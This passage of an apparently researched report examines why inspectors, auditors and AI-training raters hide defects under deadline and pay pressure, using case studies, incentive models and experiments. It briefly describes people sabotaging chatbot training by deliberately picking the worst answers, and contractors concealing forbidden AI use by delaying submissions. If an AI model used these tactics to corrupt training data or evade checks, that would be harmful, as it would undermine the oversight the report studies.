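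Engineers at Hino, Toyota's truck subsidiary, falsified emissions test results for a similar mix of reasons, and then had to keep covering it up. Investigators found that they feared missing strict targets and did not feel able to challenge their superiors, according to IET's *Toyota unit reveals it faked emissions data for 20 years*.

### Auditors who sign for work they skipped

Financial auditors work through a programme of steps, such as matching a sample of invoices to payments, and sign each one when it is complete. The firm allots hours to the job, and an auditor who runs short of time can sign for a step she has not finished. This is called premature sign-off, and it is concealment if she does it knowingly.

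Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, collected data from practising auditors on how attainable they found their time budgets and how often they engaged in "dysfunctional" behaviour, which in this field covers premature sign-off and several milder faults. The behaviour became sharply more frequent as budgets approached what auditors considered impossible to meet. If that is right, a cut that does little harm when a budget is generous may do a great deal when it is tight.

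Willett and Page, in *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, sent questionnaires to people who had recently passed the final examinations for chartered accountants in England and Wales, and found an appreciable amount of irregular auditing. Budget pressure was the most common reason for considering an irregular method in their survey, at 60.5%, according to Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, who compared surveys from several countries. But 41.1% gave the unimportance of the work as a reason, and 30.3% said that it was boring.

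Auditors can hide time pressure as well as its effects. *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour*, a survey of staff at Britain's four largest audit firms, examines both premature sign-off and the under-reporting of working time. An auditor who does every step properly but leaves her evening work off the timesheet has not falsified the audit, but she has made the budget look achievable, so whoever plans next year's audit may well set the same one.

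These surveys have a great advantage over inspection records because they cover ordinary auditors, not just those whose firms ended up in court, and ask them directly about things they knew they had done. Their weakness is that each auditor reports both the pressure and the misconduct. An auditor who has cut corners may remember the budget as impossible because that excuses her, and others will not admit to anything, even anonymously. The surveys make it very likely that auditors sometimes sign for work they have not done, but they are weaker evidence that tight budgets are the reason.

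### What scandals leave out

Deka and Sarkar (2026), in *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain*, compiled thirteen cases of false or invalid compliance evidence in the car industry that became public between 2012 and 2024. Routine document checks exposed none. Deka and Sarkar count seven as self-reported. Regulators uncovered two, customers or other outsiders uncovered two, one came to light through an internal escalation, and one through a failure in the field.

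A forged certificate that a customer's quality department spots and sends back does not make the news, so a list of public scandals will contain few such successes and cannot show that routine checks are useless. Deka and Sarkar acknowledge that their record favours spectacular failures. They also work for a company that develops compliance software, so they have a commercial interest in the shortcomings of existing checks. Their "self-reported" category can be generous. It includes Daihatsu, although the company learned of the cheating from the outside organisation that its employee had contacted.

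The same bias affects what we can learn about deadlines from scandals. Suppose 80 of 100 companies work to tight schedules, and one company in ten falsifies its tests whatever its schedule. Eight of the ten resulting scandals will involve tight schedules, even though the schedules had no effect. To learn whether deadlines matter, investigators would have to study the 72 companies with tight schedules that did not cheat, but the committees of lawyers that investigate scandals never examine those companies.

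Public cases also vary more than the Daihatsu affair suggests. Takata, a maker of airbag inflators, gave carmakers false test reports that concealed ruptures, a deadly defect. Toyota, on the other hand, once broke the test procedure by submitting data from a harder fuel-leak test, which used a barrier of 1,800 kg instead of the specified 1,100 kg. When Deka and Sarkar assigned motives to the Japanese cases, they cited pressure from volume and deadlines three times, as often as misaligned incentives and the intention to conceal.

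Research on people who haven't been accused of wrongdoing, such as the auditor surveys and Makofske's work on restaurant inspections, helps correct the picture that scandals give. Experiments are better still, such as the one in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose and paid pollution auditors. The scandals are useful for showing in detail how concealment works, including who knew, what they wrote down and why nobody else noticed.

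### Conditions that the cases of concealment share

The tap, the heap of parts at Douglas, Daihatsu's tests and premature sign-off have several things in common:

- An honest entry costs the person who makes it something straight away. The wing assembler has to stop work, the Douglas worker gets a mark in the black book, the tester at Daihatsu holds up a launch and the auditor overruns her budget.
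- A false entry looks like a true one. A tapped joint resembles a good joint, and a signature is the same whether or not the auditor did the work. Discovery takes a second look at the thing itself or at the original data, and in these cases nobody routinely took one.
- The people who could relieve the pressure either do not know about the problem or have reasons to leave it alone. The foremen at the aircraft plant knew and wanted the wings. Daihatsu's managers apparently did not know, and their staff had given up on telling them.
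- The person hiding the fault can often believe that no harm will come of it. Daihatsu's testers thought the cars were safe, and many auditors thought the skipped work unimportant. This is the least general of the four, since Takata hid ruptures that its own tests had revealed.

These conditions come from cases in which people did hide something, so they may also be present in many workplaces where nobody does. Whether someone gains by hiding a problem depends on how much trouble an honest entry would cause them, how likely they are to be caught, and what the penalty would be. Deadlines and blame both add to the trouble of an honest entry. Inspectors whose pay and standing do not depend on output should feel both less. A report on aircraft maintenance for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, called pressure to get aircraft back to the gate on time an ongoing problem, and similarly urged the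 industry to find ways to insulate inspectors from production.

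## When hiding a defect pays

A rater who notices a defect can report it or record the item as sound. The simple model below compares what she stands to lose from each choice. The model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented, so it doesn't estimate how real raters behave.

Suppose that a sound item takes her *a* minutes and earns her *w*. Reporting a defect takes *r* extra minutes, in which she could have finished *r*/*a* more items. It also brings blame, which costs her *B* on average. If she hides the defect, she has a probability *q* of losing *L*, and she bears a personal cost *m*, the value she puts on not being dishonest. Hiding pays when

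*w* × *r*/*a* + *B* > *qL* + *m*.

The left-hand side is her reporting cost. Suppose she earns $2 for a five-minute item, a report takes ten extra minutes, and she would lose a job worth $500 to her if someone found out she had hidden a defect. If we leave out blame and conscience for now, so that *B* and *m* are both zero, reporting costs her two items, or $4, and hiding costs her $500 × *q*. Hiding stops paying once *q* reaches 0.8%, or one chance in 125.

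Now suppose the report also brings a 1% chance of dismissal for missing the timer. That adds $5 of expected blame, more than the ten minutes' pay, so reporting costs $9 and *q* must reach 1.8%.

A rater paid by the hour loses no pay when she stops to report a defect, so she risks only blame. The same is true of a piece-rate worker who has run out of items, since she could not have earned anything in the ten minutes she spends writing the report.

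### Threats of dismissal

An employer who worries about hidden defects may threaten harsher punishment. But the rater can lose the same job for being slow. If *s* is the chance that a report leads to her dismissal for slowness, and there is no other blame or personal cost, hiding pays when

*w* × *r*/*a* > (*q* − *s*) × *L*.

If *s* is at least as large as *q*, no penalty is big enough to make reporting cheaper than hiding. With *s* at 1% and *q* at 0.8%, reporting a defect on a $500 job costs $9 and hiding it costs $4. On a $5,000 job, reporting costs $54 and hiding costs $40, so the gain from hiding grows from $5 to $14. If *q* were 2%, hiding would cost $10 on the $500 job and $100 on the $5,000 job, and reporting would be cheaper on both.

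If an employer is as ready to dismiss workers for slow work as for bad work, the threat of dismissal favours speed or quality, whichever the employer measures more often. That tends to be speed, because a timer covers every item and a recheck usually covers only a sample.

Many employers set a target for the average time, which is less strict than a limit on each item. If the target is 5.5 minutes an item over a batch of 40, the rater can write up two defects and still meet it, but a third would put her over. A rater who reports every defect is therefore most likely to miss the target on the batches with the most defects, which the developer most needs to hear about.

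### Rewarding what the employer can measure

So far the rater's pay has been a given. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how strongly an employer should reward one task when the worker has others to do. Theirs is the theory that Hong and colleagues later tried out in Chinese factories. In the simplest case, the employer can measure speed exactly but can't measure care at all, and the best bonus for each unit of effort on speed is

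*α* = *v*₁ − *kv*₂.

Here *v*₁ is the employer's gain from one more unit of effort on speed, *v*₂ is the gain from one more unit of effort on care, and *k* is the amount of care the worker gives up for each extra unit of speed. In the earlier example, a bonus of 3 raised effort on quantity by 4 and lowered effort on quality by 2, so *k* is ½. If a unit of speed is worth $3 to the employer and a unit of care $6, the best bonus is zero. If care is worth more than that, the formula gives a negative bonus, which would pay people to slow down. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that workers who can freely reduce their measured output would exploit such a scheme, so the employer does best to offer no bonus.

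Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a starker result with the example of a builder working on a house. The owner can see when he finishes but can't measure his attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. In the model, effort on the two is completely interchangeable. Any bonus for finishing on time therefore leads him to put all his effort into meeting the deadline, so a fixed fee is best. He still does some work for a fixed fee because they assume that people enjoy working up to a point and will divide that effort as the employer asks. That assumption may not hold for a rater who has already judged hundreds of chatbot answers.

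According to the theory, an employer can protect care without measuring it by weakening the reward for speed, or by splitting the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. A vendor might let piece-rate raters flag a suspicious answer with one click and pay someone else by the hour to investigate it. Reporting would then take seconds, but the raters would still have to read carefully enough to become suspicious.

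The theory deals with how people divide their effort, so it predicts misses and skipped checks more directly than lies. But lying can be the easiest way to improve a measured result. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a schoolteacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her classes the answers to statewide tests to raise her performance rating.

### Pay and detection

Losing a job hurts only as much as the job is better than the next one available. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, built on this point to argue that better pay could keep police and other enforcers honest. The economist Ben Olken gives a short version of their argument in *Corruption Lecture* (2017). An enforcer can take a bribe *b*. With probability *p* someone finds out, and he forfeits the bribe and has to work elsewhere at the ordinary wage. Otherwise he keeps both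 the bribe and his job. He gains nothing by cheating if his pay exceeds the ordinary wage by at least

*b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

For the rater, the "bribe" is the $4 she saves by not writing a report. If *p* is 0.8%, the premium has to be $496. This is slightly less than the $500 in the first example because the formula assumes that an enforcer who is caught forfeits his bribe, whereas the rater keeps the time she saved. If *p* doubles to 1.6%, a premium of $246 is enough. Higher pay can make up for rarer checks, but it does nothing if there are no checks at all. Checks don't deter a rater who earns the going rate and can start an equivalent job tomorrow, and the timer won't put much pressure on her either.

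Taken literally, the formula implies that checks should be very rare and jobs very valuable. Becker and Stigler suggested that the employer could recover the premium by charging people for the job when they start. Olken objects that an employer who has collected a large entry fee has a motive to dismiss people without cause.

Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, asked why firms don't rely on rare checks and huge penalties. American firms looked at every expense claim, at least briefly, although the theory predicts that they would examine a few and punish cheats severely. Dickens and colleagues concluded that the most likely reasons were legal limits on penalty clauses and the damage harsh punishment does to morale. If so, employers can't raise *L* as far as they like, so they have to spend money on *q*.

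Some evidence on how pay and checks work together comes from public hospitals in Buenos Aires, where a crackdown on corruption began in 1996. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, found that the prices hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by 15% in the first nine months. When monitoring later eased, prices rose again but stayed 10% below their original level. In the results that Olken reproduces, higher pay for purchasing officers was clearly associated with lower prices only in this later period. This fits the theory that good pay deters corruption only if officers fear losing their jobs, and makes little difference when checks are so intense that even badly paid officers are careful. However, prices are an indirect measure of corruption, and the officers' pay was not randomly assigned.

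Olken's experiment on villages building roads in Indonesia shows that *q* can stay low even when checks are certain. Telling villages that government auditors would definitely come, when the usual chance was 4%, cut the share of road spending that went missing from about 28% to 19%. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and procedures officials hadn't followed, which didn't prove theft. Villages facing an audit also gave more of the paid work to officials' relatives, a practice the auditors didn't examine.

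A rater's *q* is also the product of several probabilities. Suppose a reviewer rechecks 5% of items and spots 80% of the defects in that sample, and the employer decides in a fifth of those cases that the rater knew about the defect. Her chance of losing the job for hiding a defect is then 0.8%, although the vendor can truthfully tell its client that it rechecks 5% of the work.

### Supervisors and colleagues

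A team lead often shares the rater's quota. Suppose the lead earns $1 for each item the team completes. The ten minutes the rater spends on a report then cost the lead $2, so silence is worth $6 to the two of them together. If the rater would lose her job on discovery and the lead would lose nothing, silence pays for the pair until *q* reaches 1.2%. If the lead would also lose $500, the threshold falls to 0.6%. But if the lead also rechecks the rater's work, *q* includes only the chance that somebody outside the team finds out.

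Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed a similar arrangement in a factory. A production engineer samples a worker's pieces and tells the employer how many are faulty. If the engineer's pay is the same whatever he reports, he has no motive to lie unless the worker can secretly reward him for leniency. In that case, the two of them gain by understating the faults and sharing the benefit. In Tirole's extreme case, where the employer sees only that the pieces have arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and the employer would do better without him. The reward need not be money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations mostly sided with their workers and that managers struggled to get information from them.

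The same problem arises when a contractor pays a subcontractor on terms that the client can't see. If a developer pays a vendor based on how accurate the vendor says its raters are, the vendor has a reason to report few errors. A flat fee removes that reason only if the vendor can report many errors without losing its next contract. Tirole also argues that long relationships make such coalitions easier to sustain, which may be why some organisations rotate their inspectors or hire outside consultants.

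Raters who hide defects can put honest colleagues at risk of dismissal, even without colluding. Suppose every rater receives 40 items, two of them defective. A rater who reports both defects needs 220 minutes, and one who hides both needs 200. The vendor dismisses anyone more than 5% slower than the group's average. If everyone reports their defects, an honest rater takes exactly the average time. Once more than about 52% of her colleagues hide theirs, the average drops enough to put her over the limit, even though she works as fast as before. Her *B* then jumps, and if she starts hiding defects too, she lowers the average further for the rest.

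Olken describes a related tipping point that arises when cheating becomes harder to detect as more people do it. The same workforce on the same pay can then end up almost entirely honest or almost entirely dishonest, and a brief crackdown may have lasting effects. The raters' vendor could avoid this problem by basing its limit on how long honest work takes rather than on the group's average.

An experiment with more than 80 workers making fundraising calls supports the worry about comparing colleagues. According to *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, paying workers by their performance relative to one another raised productivity compared with a fixed wage but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage.

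### Pride, arithmetic and doubt

Many checkers take pride in their work, so leaving *m* at zero is unrealistic. If the rater values her honesty at $5 a defect, she will give up $4 to report one even when nobody could catch her. When the timer raises the reporting cost to $9, that $5 falls $4 short, and *q* must reach 0.8% to make up the difference.

Experiments suggest that *m* is often substantial. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, combined 72 studies in which more than 32,000 people privately saw a random result, such as a die roll, and received more money for reporting a better one. The experimenters could not tell whether a particular person had lied. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and this held when the stakes were up to 500 times higher. The published version (2019) draws on 90 studies and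 also concludes that people lie surprisingly little.

These people were reporting die rolls, however, with no supervisor waiting for their next item. Abeler and colleagues also found that people wanted to look honest as well as be honest. When the better result rose from 10% to 60% of draws, which made a lie less conspicuous, the share of people with a bad draw who lied about it rose by almost 30 percentage points. Most items that a checker sees are sound, so calling a defective one sound arouses little suspicion, and hiding a rare defect may trouble her less than the average result suggests. But leading people to expect more high reports from others did not make them lie more. If that holds at work, checkers who hide defects do more harm by shifting the vendor's speed limit than by setting a bad example.

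Feelings about the employer matter too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a study of 768 employees at an American telemarketing company, in which those with below-median scores for attitude logged 79% more bad calls. The researchers argue that conscience restrains some employees and that monitoring may weaken it. Suppose extra rechecks raise *q* from 0.8% to 1%, which makes hiding a defect cost $1 more. If the rater resents the rechecks enough that her *m* falls by $2, hiding becomes more attractive.

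Few people will estimate *q* to within a tenth of a percent. A rater sees the timer on every item, but she may never have heard of anyone losing a job over a hidden defect, so she may treat *q* as zero. After one well-known dismissal, she may overestimate it. The model therefore predicts which changes encourage hiding better than it predicts how many people will hide defects.

It also assumes that she knows the item is defective, when often she only suspects it. If she puts the chance of a defect at *d*, passing the item costs her *d*(*qL* + *m*) on average, while reporting it costs the same as before. If *q* is 1%, *L* is $500 and *m* is zero, passing a certain defect costs her $5. If reporting costs $4, she reports only when she is more than 80% sure. If it costs $9, she stays quiet even when she is certain. Money therefore sets her threshold for flagging an item, and she also has less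 reason to look closely, since finding a defect she won't report does her no good.

### Paying for findings, and what else can change

A bounty for each accepted finding reverses the bias. Someone who hides a defect forgoes the bounty, so the bounty belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality. In the first example, any bounty above $4 makes reporting profitable even if nobody rechecks. But a bounty can also make it profitable to report sound items as defective. If a false finding takes the same ten minutes to write and the bounty is $20, inventing one is profitable whenever reviewers accept more than a fifth of them, leaving aside conscience and penalties. Becker and Stigler saw the need for a penalty. They proposed rewarding enforcers from the fines of the people they caught, but making an enforcer who lost a case pay the defendant's legal costs.

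Without bounties, a remedy can still change three things. It can lower the cost of reporting. If the write-up takes two minutes instead of ten, it costs the rater 80 cents, and a *q* of 0.16% is enough to deter her from hiding the defect. A remedy can also raise the chance of detection, by having someone independent recheck more items or by keeping better evidence of what the rater knew. And it can change who gains from silence and by how much, whether that is the team lead with her $2, the vendor with a contract to renew or the manager with a launch date.

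## Raters who work against a timer

The rater in the model had five minutes for an item and lost money whenever she stopped to write a report. Some real raters work on similar terms. One who rates content for the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a task that allowed five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even though the video might last three hours. A rater who spent ten minutes on the task would still receive five minutes' pay.

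Another Telus rater put the company's pay at $12 to $14 an hour. At $14, a task capped at five paid minutes earns $1.17, and a rater who spends ten minutes on it makes $7 an hour. The cap makes this hourly wage close to a piece rate.

A former Outlier worker described a harsher rule. On some projects, a task expired after a set time, such as an hour, and anyone who hadn't finished got nothing. Suppose a rater on $20 an hour has spent 55 minutes on a task when she notices a mistake that will take ten minutes to write up. If her employer stops paying at the hour, the write-up costs her five minutes' pay, or $1.67. If the task expires at the hour, the write-up costs her $20. The expiry rule gives her the most reason to hide faults she finds late, which may well be the ones that took the most careful reading.

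According to OSnews, documents that Bloomberg obtained in 2023 showed that Google's contract raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. In 2025 a rater at Digitive, one of the staffing firms involved in GlobalLogic's work for Google, still had five minutes per task. She told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she felt like "a factory worker for knowledge".

In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, part-time employees earned a median of $14.60 an hour, while full-time employees and independent contractors earned about $21. These rates cover only paid time. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid when no tasks were available.

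Some raters are content with the arrangement. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist, rates chatbot conversations for Outlier in 30-minute blocks. She told Nieman Lab that most projects paid $17 to $20 an hour and that the work was an "incredibly helpful" source of income.

### What the survey can show

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. Among those who had to meet an average time, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Workers also described pressure from further up the contracting chain. One at Digitive recalled the man in charge of Google's rating projects telling raters at a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". He explained that the project wasn't theirs yet, so their speed was part of the bid.

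More than 60% said that short timers had led them to skip a task or pass it to someone else at least occasionally, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping is honest, because a rater who skips an essay she can't read in five minutes leaves a gap in the data rather than a false score. The published findings are good evidence of haste but hardly any evidence of concealment, since they give no figure for how many raters had scored an answer they hadn't read or approved one they thought was wrong.

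The survey's sponsor, AWU-CWA, also had a stake in the subject, since it organises raters and was campaigning for better pay at GlobalLogic. It piloted the questions on its own members, and recruitment through social media and workers' networks probably reached unhappy raters more easily than contented ones. Friends who shared the survey may also work on the same few projects, so the 160 answers may describe far fewer than 160 separate experiences. The respondents named 28 vendors, which suggests some variety, but the sample is small given an estimate in The Nation (2025) that Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers.

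These weaknesses affect some answers more than others. A disgruntled rater may exaggerate how often five minutes is too short, but she is less likely to be wrong about whether she has a timer. Raters could also underreport dishonesty, since those who score answers they haven't read have little reason to admit it to a union that wants the public to trust their work.

Recruiting in the workplace might have reached a wider group, but it is also difficult. Ricardo Levario, who led a team of raters, said GlobalLogic restricted what staff could discuss in its online social spaces after he circulated an earlier union survey about pay (Fortune, 2025).

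Journalists have found similar discontent without relying on the survey. Tangermann, in *AI Grunt Work*, summarises an investigation by The Guardian into the thousands of contractors who train Google's Gemini chatbot, many of whom described poor conditions and disturbing material. HR Grapevine's *Google AI contractors fired amid work conditions dispute* (2025) covers more than 200 contractors who say they lost their jobs without warning that August. The workers allege that the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation. These accounts share some witnesses with the union's study. Andrew Lauzon, a union member who says GlobalLogic dismissed him, appears in both the HR Grapevine article and the study.

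### "I can't judge this"

Until late 2024, guidelines told GlobalLogic raters working on Gemini to skip tasks for which they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. That December, TechCrunch reported that Google had withdrawn this option. Raters were now told to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that the subject was outside their knowledge. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful. Engadget and Android Authority both relied on TechCrunch's reporting for the change, so the three articles amount to one investigation.

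Google told Engadget that the raters do many kinds of work across its products and that their feedback is valuable. The new rule is defensible because someone who knows no medicine can still tell whether a medical answer is clear, polite and responsive to the question, and the old rule discarded that information.

The problem arises when the developer combines the scores. Suppose five raters score an answer about a rare disease from 1 to 5. Two of them know the disease and give the answer a 2, because the treatment it recommends doesn't work. The other three find it clear and well organised, give it a 4 and add the note. Under the old rule those three would have skipped the task, and the average would have been 2. Under the new rule it is 3.2, so the answer looks mediocre instead of wrong, even though all five raters were honest. An engineer who reads the notes can set the three scores aside,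 but a program that only averages the scores will include them.

A rater at another of GlobalLogic's staffing firms told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a response that recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. The rater called the claim completely false. Someone who had never heard of the disorder might have missed the error and praised the response for its layout.

The timer makes raters less likely to write the note, because the target may not leave time for it. Without the note, a rater's score looks exactly like an expert's. If she forgot it, the developer has lost some information, but if she knows the score suggests a competence she lacks and leaves the note out to save time, she is softening the result, which is concealment. Often she won't have thought about it that clearly.

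Even where raters can skip freely, skipping may cost them money. A rater with more tasks in her queue loses only the minutes she spent before giving up, but one with an empty queue loses the pay for the task and goes back to waiting, which is usually unpaid. Vendors that are short of work may therefore get more confident scores from people who can't judge the answer.

Sometimes the instructions ask for a shallow check. In 2023 Google told some of the people grading Bard, its chatbot at the time, to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and said they didn't need to do "a rigorous fact check". According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, one training example asked them to assess the dose that Bard recommended for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Raters who followed these instructions hid nothing from Google, which had chosen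 the standard, but anyone who later used the scores without knowing the standard could have thought the answers had been checked more carefully than they were.

In a video interview that AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote, Lauzon described another such instruction. He said raters who didn't know something were to "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes and move on". He said management wanted as many data points as possible and didn't want anyone spending an hour on independent research. A rater who does this is checking the system's output with that same system or a closely related one.

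### Hidden use of AI

Asking a chatbot is a shortcut that raters hide when their employer forbids it. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, who read conversations or other data and judge or improve the model's responses. An internal document he obtained shows that these projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three said that people had lost their work for using AI, and one called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said that "tons" of people had been caught.

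One of the three admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them.

This is the clearest evidence of concealment in AI rating. The contractor knew the rule, broke it and submitted the result as their own judgement. The score may have been accurate, but the record showed a human check that never took place. The contractor concealed a fault in the test, but Cox's sources don't describe anyone noticing a fault in the model and passing it.

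The case is much weaker evidence about timers. The contractor who admitted using AI spoke of needing "a little boost" and of feeling "no joy in the work", which sounds more like boredom than deadline pressure. Boredom also came up often in the survey of English and Welsh accountants. The word "tons" is also too vague to show what share of raters use AI, or whether they use it more on projects with tight targets.

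The dismissals are also an uncertain guide to how many raters use AI against the rules. Under their instructions, reviewers, who are contractors themselves, may not use AI detection software because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and work finished very quickly, and judge the overall pattern. They mustn't tell suspected raters what raised suspicion, since that would help people hide their AI use. A rater who uses AI can avoid suspicion by waiting before submitting, while an honest rater who writes fast and often uses dashes may be suspected. If the project also has a time target, the honest rater has to meet it without working so fast that a reviewer suspects her.

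A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about ignoring the answers and choosing one at random, or deliberately choosing the worst one to sabotage the training. This is plainly concealment, but again haste was not the cause; the contractor objected to the work itself.

### The price of a correction

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how raters would have behaved if reporting a fault had been easier, which testimony can't show. Its experiment varied the effort that a correction took. The researchers recruited 2,784 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it "according to the AI", which the participant had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the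 figures themselves and included errors of the kinds that language models make.

When they rejected a figure, half the participants only had to click "incorrect", while the other half also had to find the right figure in the table and type it in. Everyone received £1.95 for the whole job, so the extra work was unpaid. Beck and colleagues took the idea from research on surveys, where people learn that certain answers lead to follow-up questions and begin to avoid those answers.

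The participants who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%), although the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised people's threshold for flagging an error without making them worse at distinguishing correct suggestions from wrong ones.

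An employer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the extra step was harmless. Accuracy gives a needless correction the same weight as a missed error, but in AI evaluation a needless correction may make a colleague check the answer again, while a missed error may reach the public. Bad answers also tend to be much rarer than they were here, where four of the seven tables that counted towards the result contained an error. If 50 of 1,000 answers were bad, a rater who approved all 1,000 would still be 95% accurate.

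Beck and colleagues couldn't tell whether participants noticed errors and let them pass to avoid the typing, or looked less carefully because finding an error would mean more work. The timings don't settle this, since participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong suggestion and 55 seconds on tables with a correct one. Nobody worked to a timer, so the experiment measures the effect of making errors more work to report, not of throughput pressure in general.

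The researchers promised half the participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The sum may have been too small or the chance of winning it too remote, or people may already have been doing their best at a hard task. Attitudes mattered more. Among participants surveyed about AI a week earlier, those who were sceptical of it caught more of its errors than those who liked it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects, which is broadly consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory.

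### By the hour or by the item

Much of the worry about raters' pay concerns piece rates, but few researchers have compared piece rates with another pay system on the same AI work. Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) come closest, in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*. The IBM researchers needed difficult conversations to test chatbots that answer from a collection of documents. The annotator asks a question, checks the passages that the system retrieves, searches for better ones and edits the answer until it is right. A good conversation is hard for the chatbot, so it should need many edits.

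Seven annotators at IBM did this work for an hourly wage. Forty others worked through an outside vendor, which paid them for each conversation that IBM or the vendor accepted. If a reviewer rejected a conversation, the annotator might have to redo it without pay.

| Average per conversation | Paid per accepted conversation | Paid by the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Turns (a question and its answer) | 4.2 | 7.6 |
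| Turns with an edited answer | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Searches | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Different relevant passages | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| Time reported | 30–45 minutes | 60–75 minutes |

The hourly workers' conversations were longer and harder, and reviewers accepted 87% of them, compared with 69% of the outsiders'. The true gap may be larger, because the vendor's own quality team had rejected 309 of the outsiders' 800 conversations before Rosenthal and colleagues reviewed a sample of the rest. If that sample was typical, only about 42% of the 800 would have passed both reviews. Reviewers accepted 72% of conversations that a language model had written on its own, slightly more than the outsiders' 69%, though those conversations were less varied.

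Both groups spent about nine minutes on each turn, so the table doesn't quite support the idea that the piece-rate workers rushed. They mostly saved time by stopping after fewer turns, which makes sense for people whose pay doesn't rise with length. They also edited a smaller share of the answers and, by their own account, read fewer passages per turn on average. Paying only for accepted work maintained the qualities that reviewers insisted on but gave annotators no reason to do more.

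The two groups differed in much more than pay. The insiders could message the researchers and get an immediate answer, while the outsiders' questions went through the vendor, which also decided how to pass on feedback. Five of the seven insiders had at least five years' experience, while 16 of the 24 outsiders who answered a survey had less than three. Most of the insiders were over 60, and few of the outsiders were close to that age. The insiders also did the reviewing, so they may have favoured work like their own, although automatic checks had found at least one problem in 74% of the outsiders' conversations that the insiders rejected.

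An early pilot suggests that pay wasn't the whole cause. Before the researchers gave detailed feedback, the outsiders averaged 4.0 turns and 1.1 edits, and the insiders 3.7 turns and 1.5 edits. If the two groups' pay arrangements were already in place, the difference in pay had by itself barely affected the work. The groups diverged when the researchers asked for harder conversations and explained to the insiders in online meetings what they meant. Pay may still have mattered then, because only the outsiders would have been doing the extra work for no extra pay. The study can't separate the two explanations. It contains no sign that the outsiders hid anything, and several described doing the steps in the wrong order, which looks more like misunderstanding than deceit.

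When a study measures how long workers take, both hourly pay and bonuses for speed can distort the result. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 100 office tasks with the time people needed to do it without AI, in order to compare the cost of human and machine work. The average was 2.32 hours. People paid by the hour have no reason to hurry, so their times may be too long. A bonus for speed would correct that but would tempt them to cut corners, and a quality check before payment would catch only the faults that the checker looks for. Secret use of a chatbot would be especially damaging, because the recorded time would no longer measure unaided human work.

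### Can averaging repair the damage?

Developers often collect several scores for the same answer, so careless mistakes tend to cancel out. The saboteur who spoke to Cox doubted whether the bad choices made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. If honest raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time and a tenth of the workforce chooses at random, the better answer still gets 77% of the votes, or 72% if that tenth always chooses the worse answer.

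Averaging fails when most raters make the same mistake. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, which anyone could find by comparing two numbers. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. A coin would have done better. If each rater judges independently, a majority vote changes those rates as follows:

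| Raters | Swapped digits caught | Rule errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 31% |
| 3 | 91% | 23% |
| 5 | 96% | 18% |

Adding raters reduces errors on easy items but increases them on hard ones. The remedy for the hard items is to let raters who don't know the rules skip them, as Google's old skip rule did. A developer could also use questions with known answers to identify the raters who know the rules, and give their ratings more weight.

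Raters aren't independent. If three of five take a wrong answer from the same chatbot, they outvote the two who looked the answer up. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who started from a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors than people who worked unaided. Such raters also agree with one another more often, so a developer who judges quality by agreement would think the scores had improved. Treating a lone dissenter as noise is also a mistake, because one low score among four high ones may come from the only person who read to the end.

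### Automated judges

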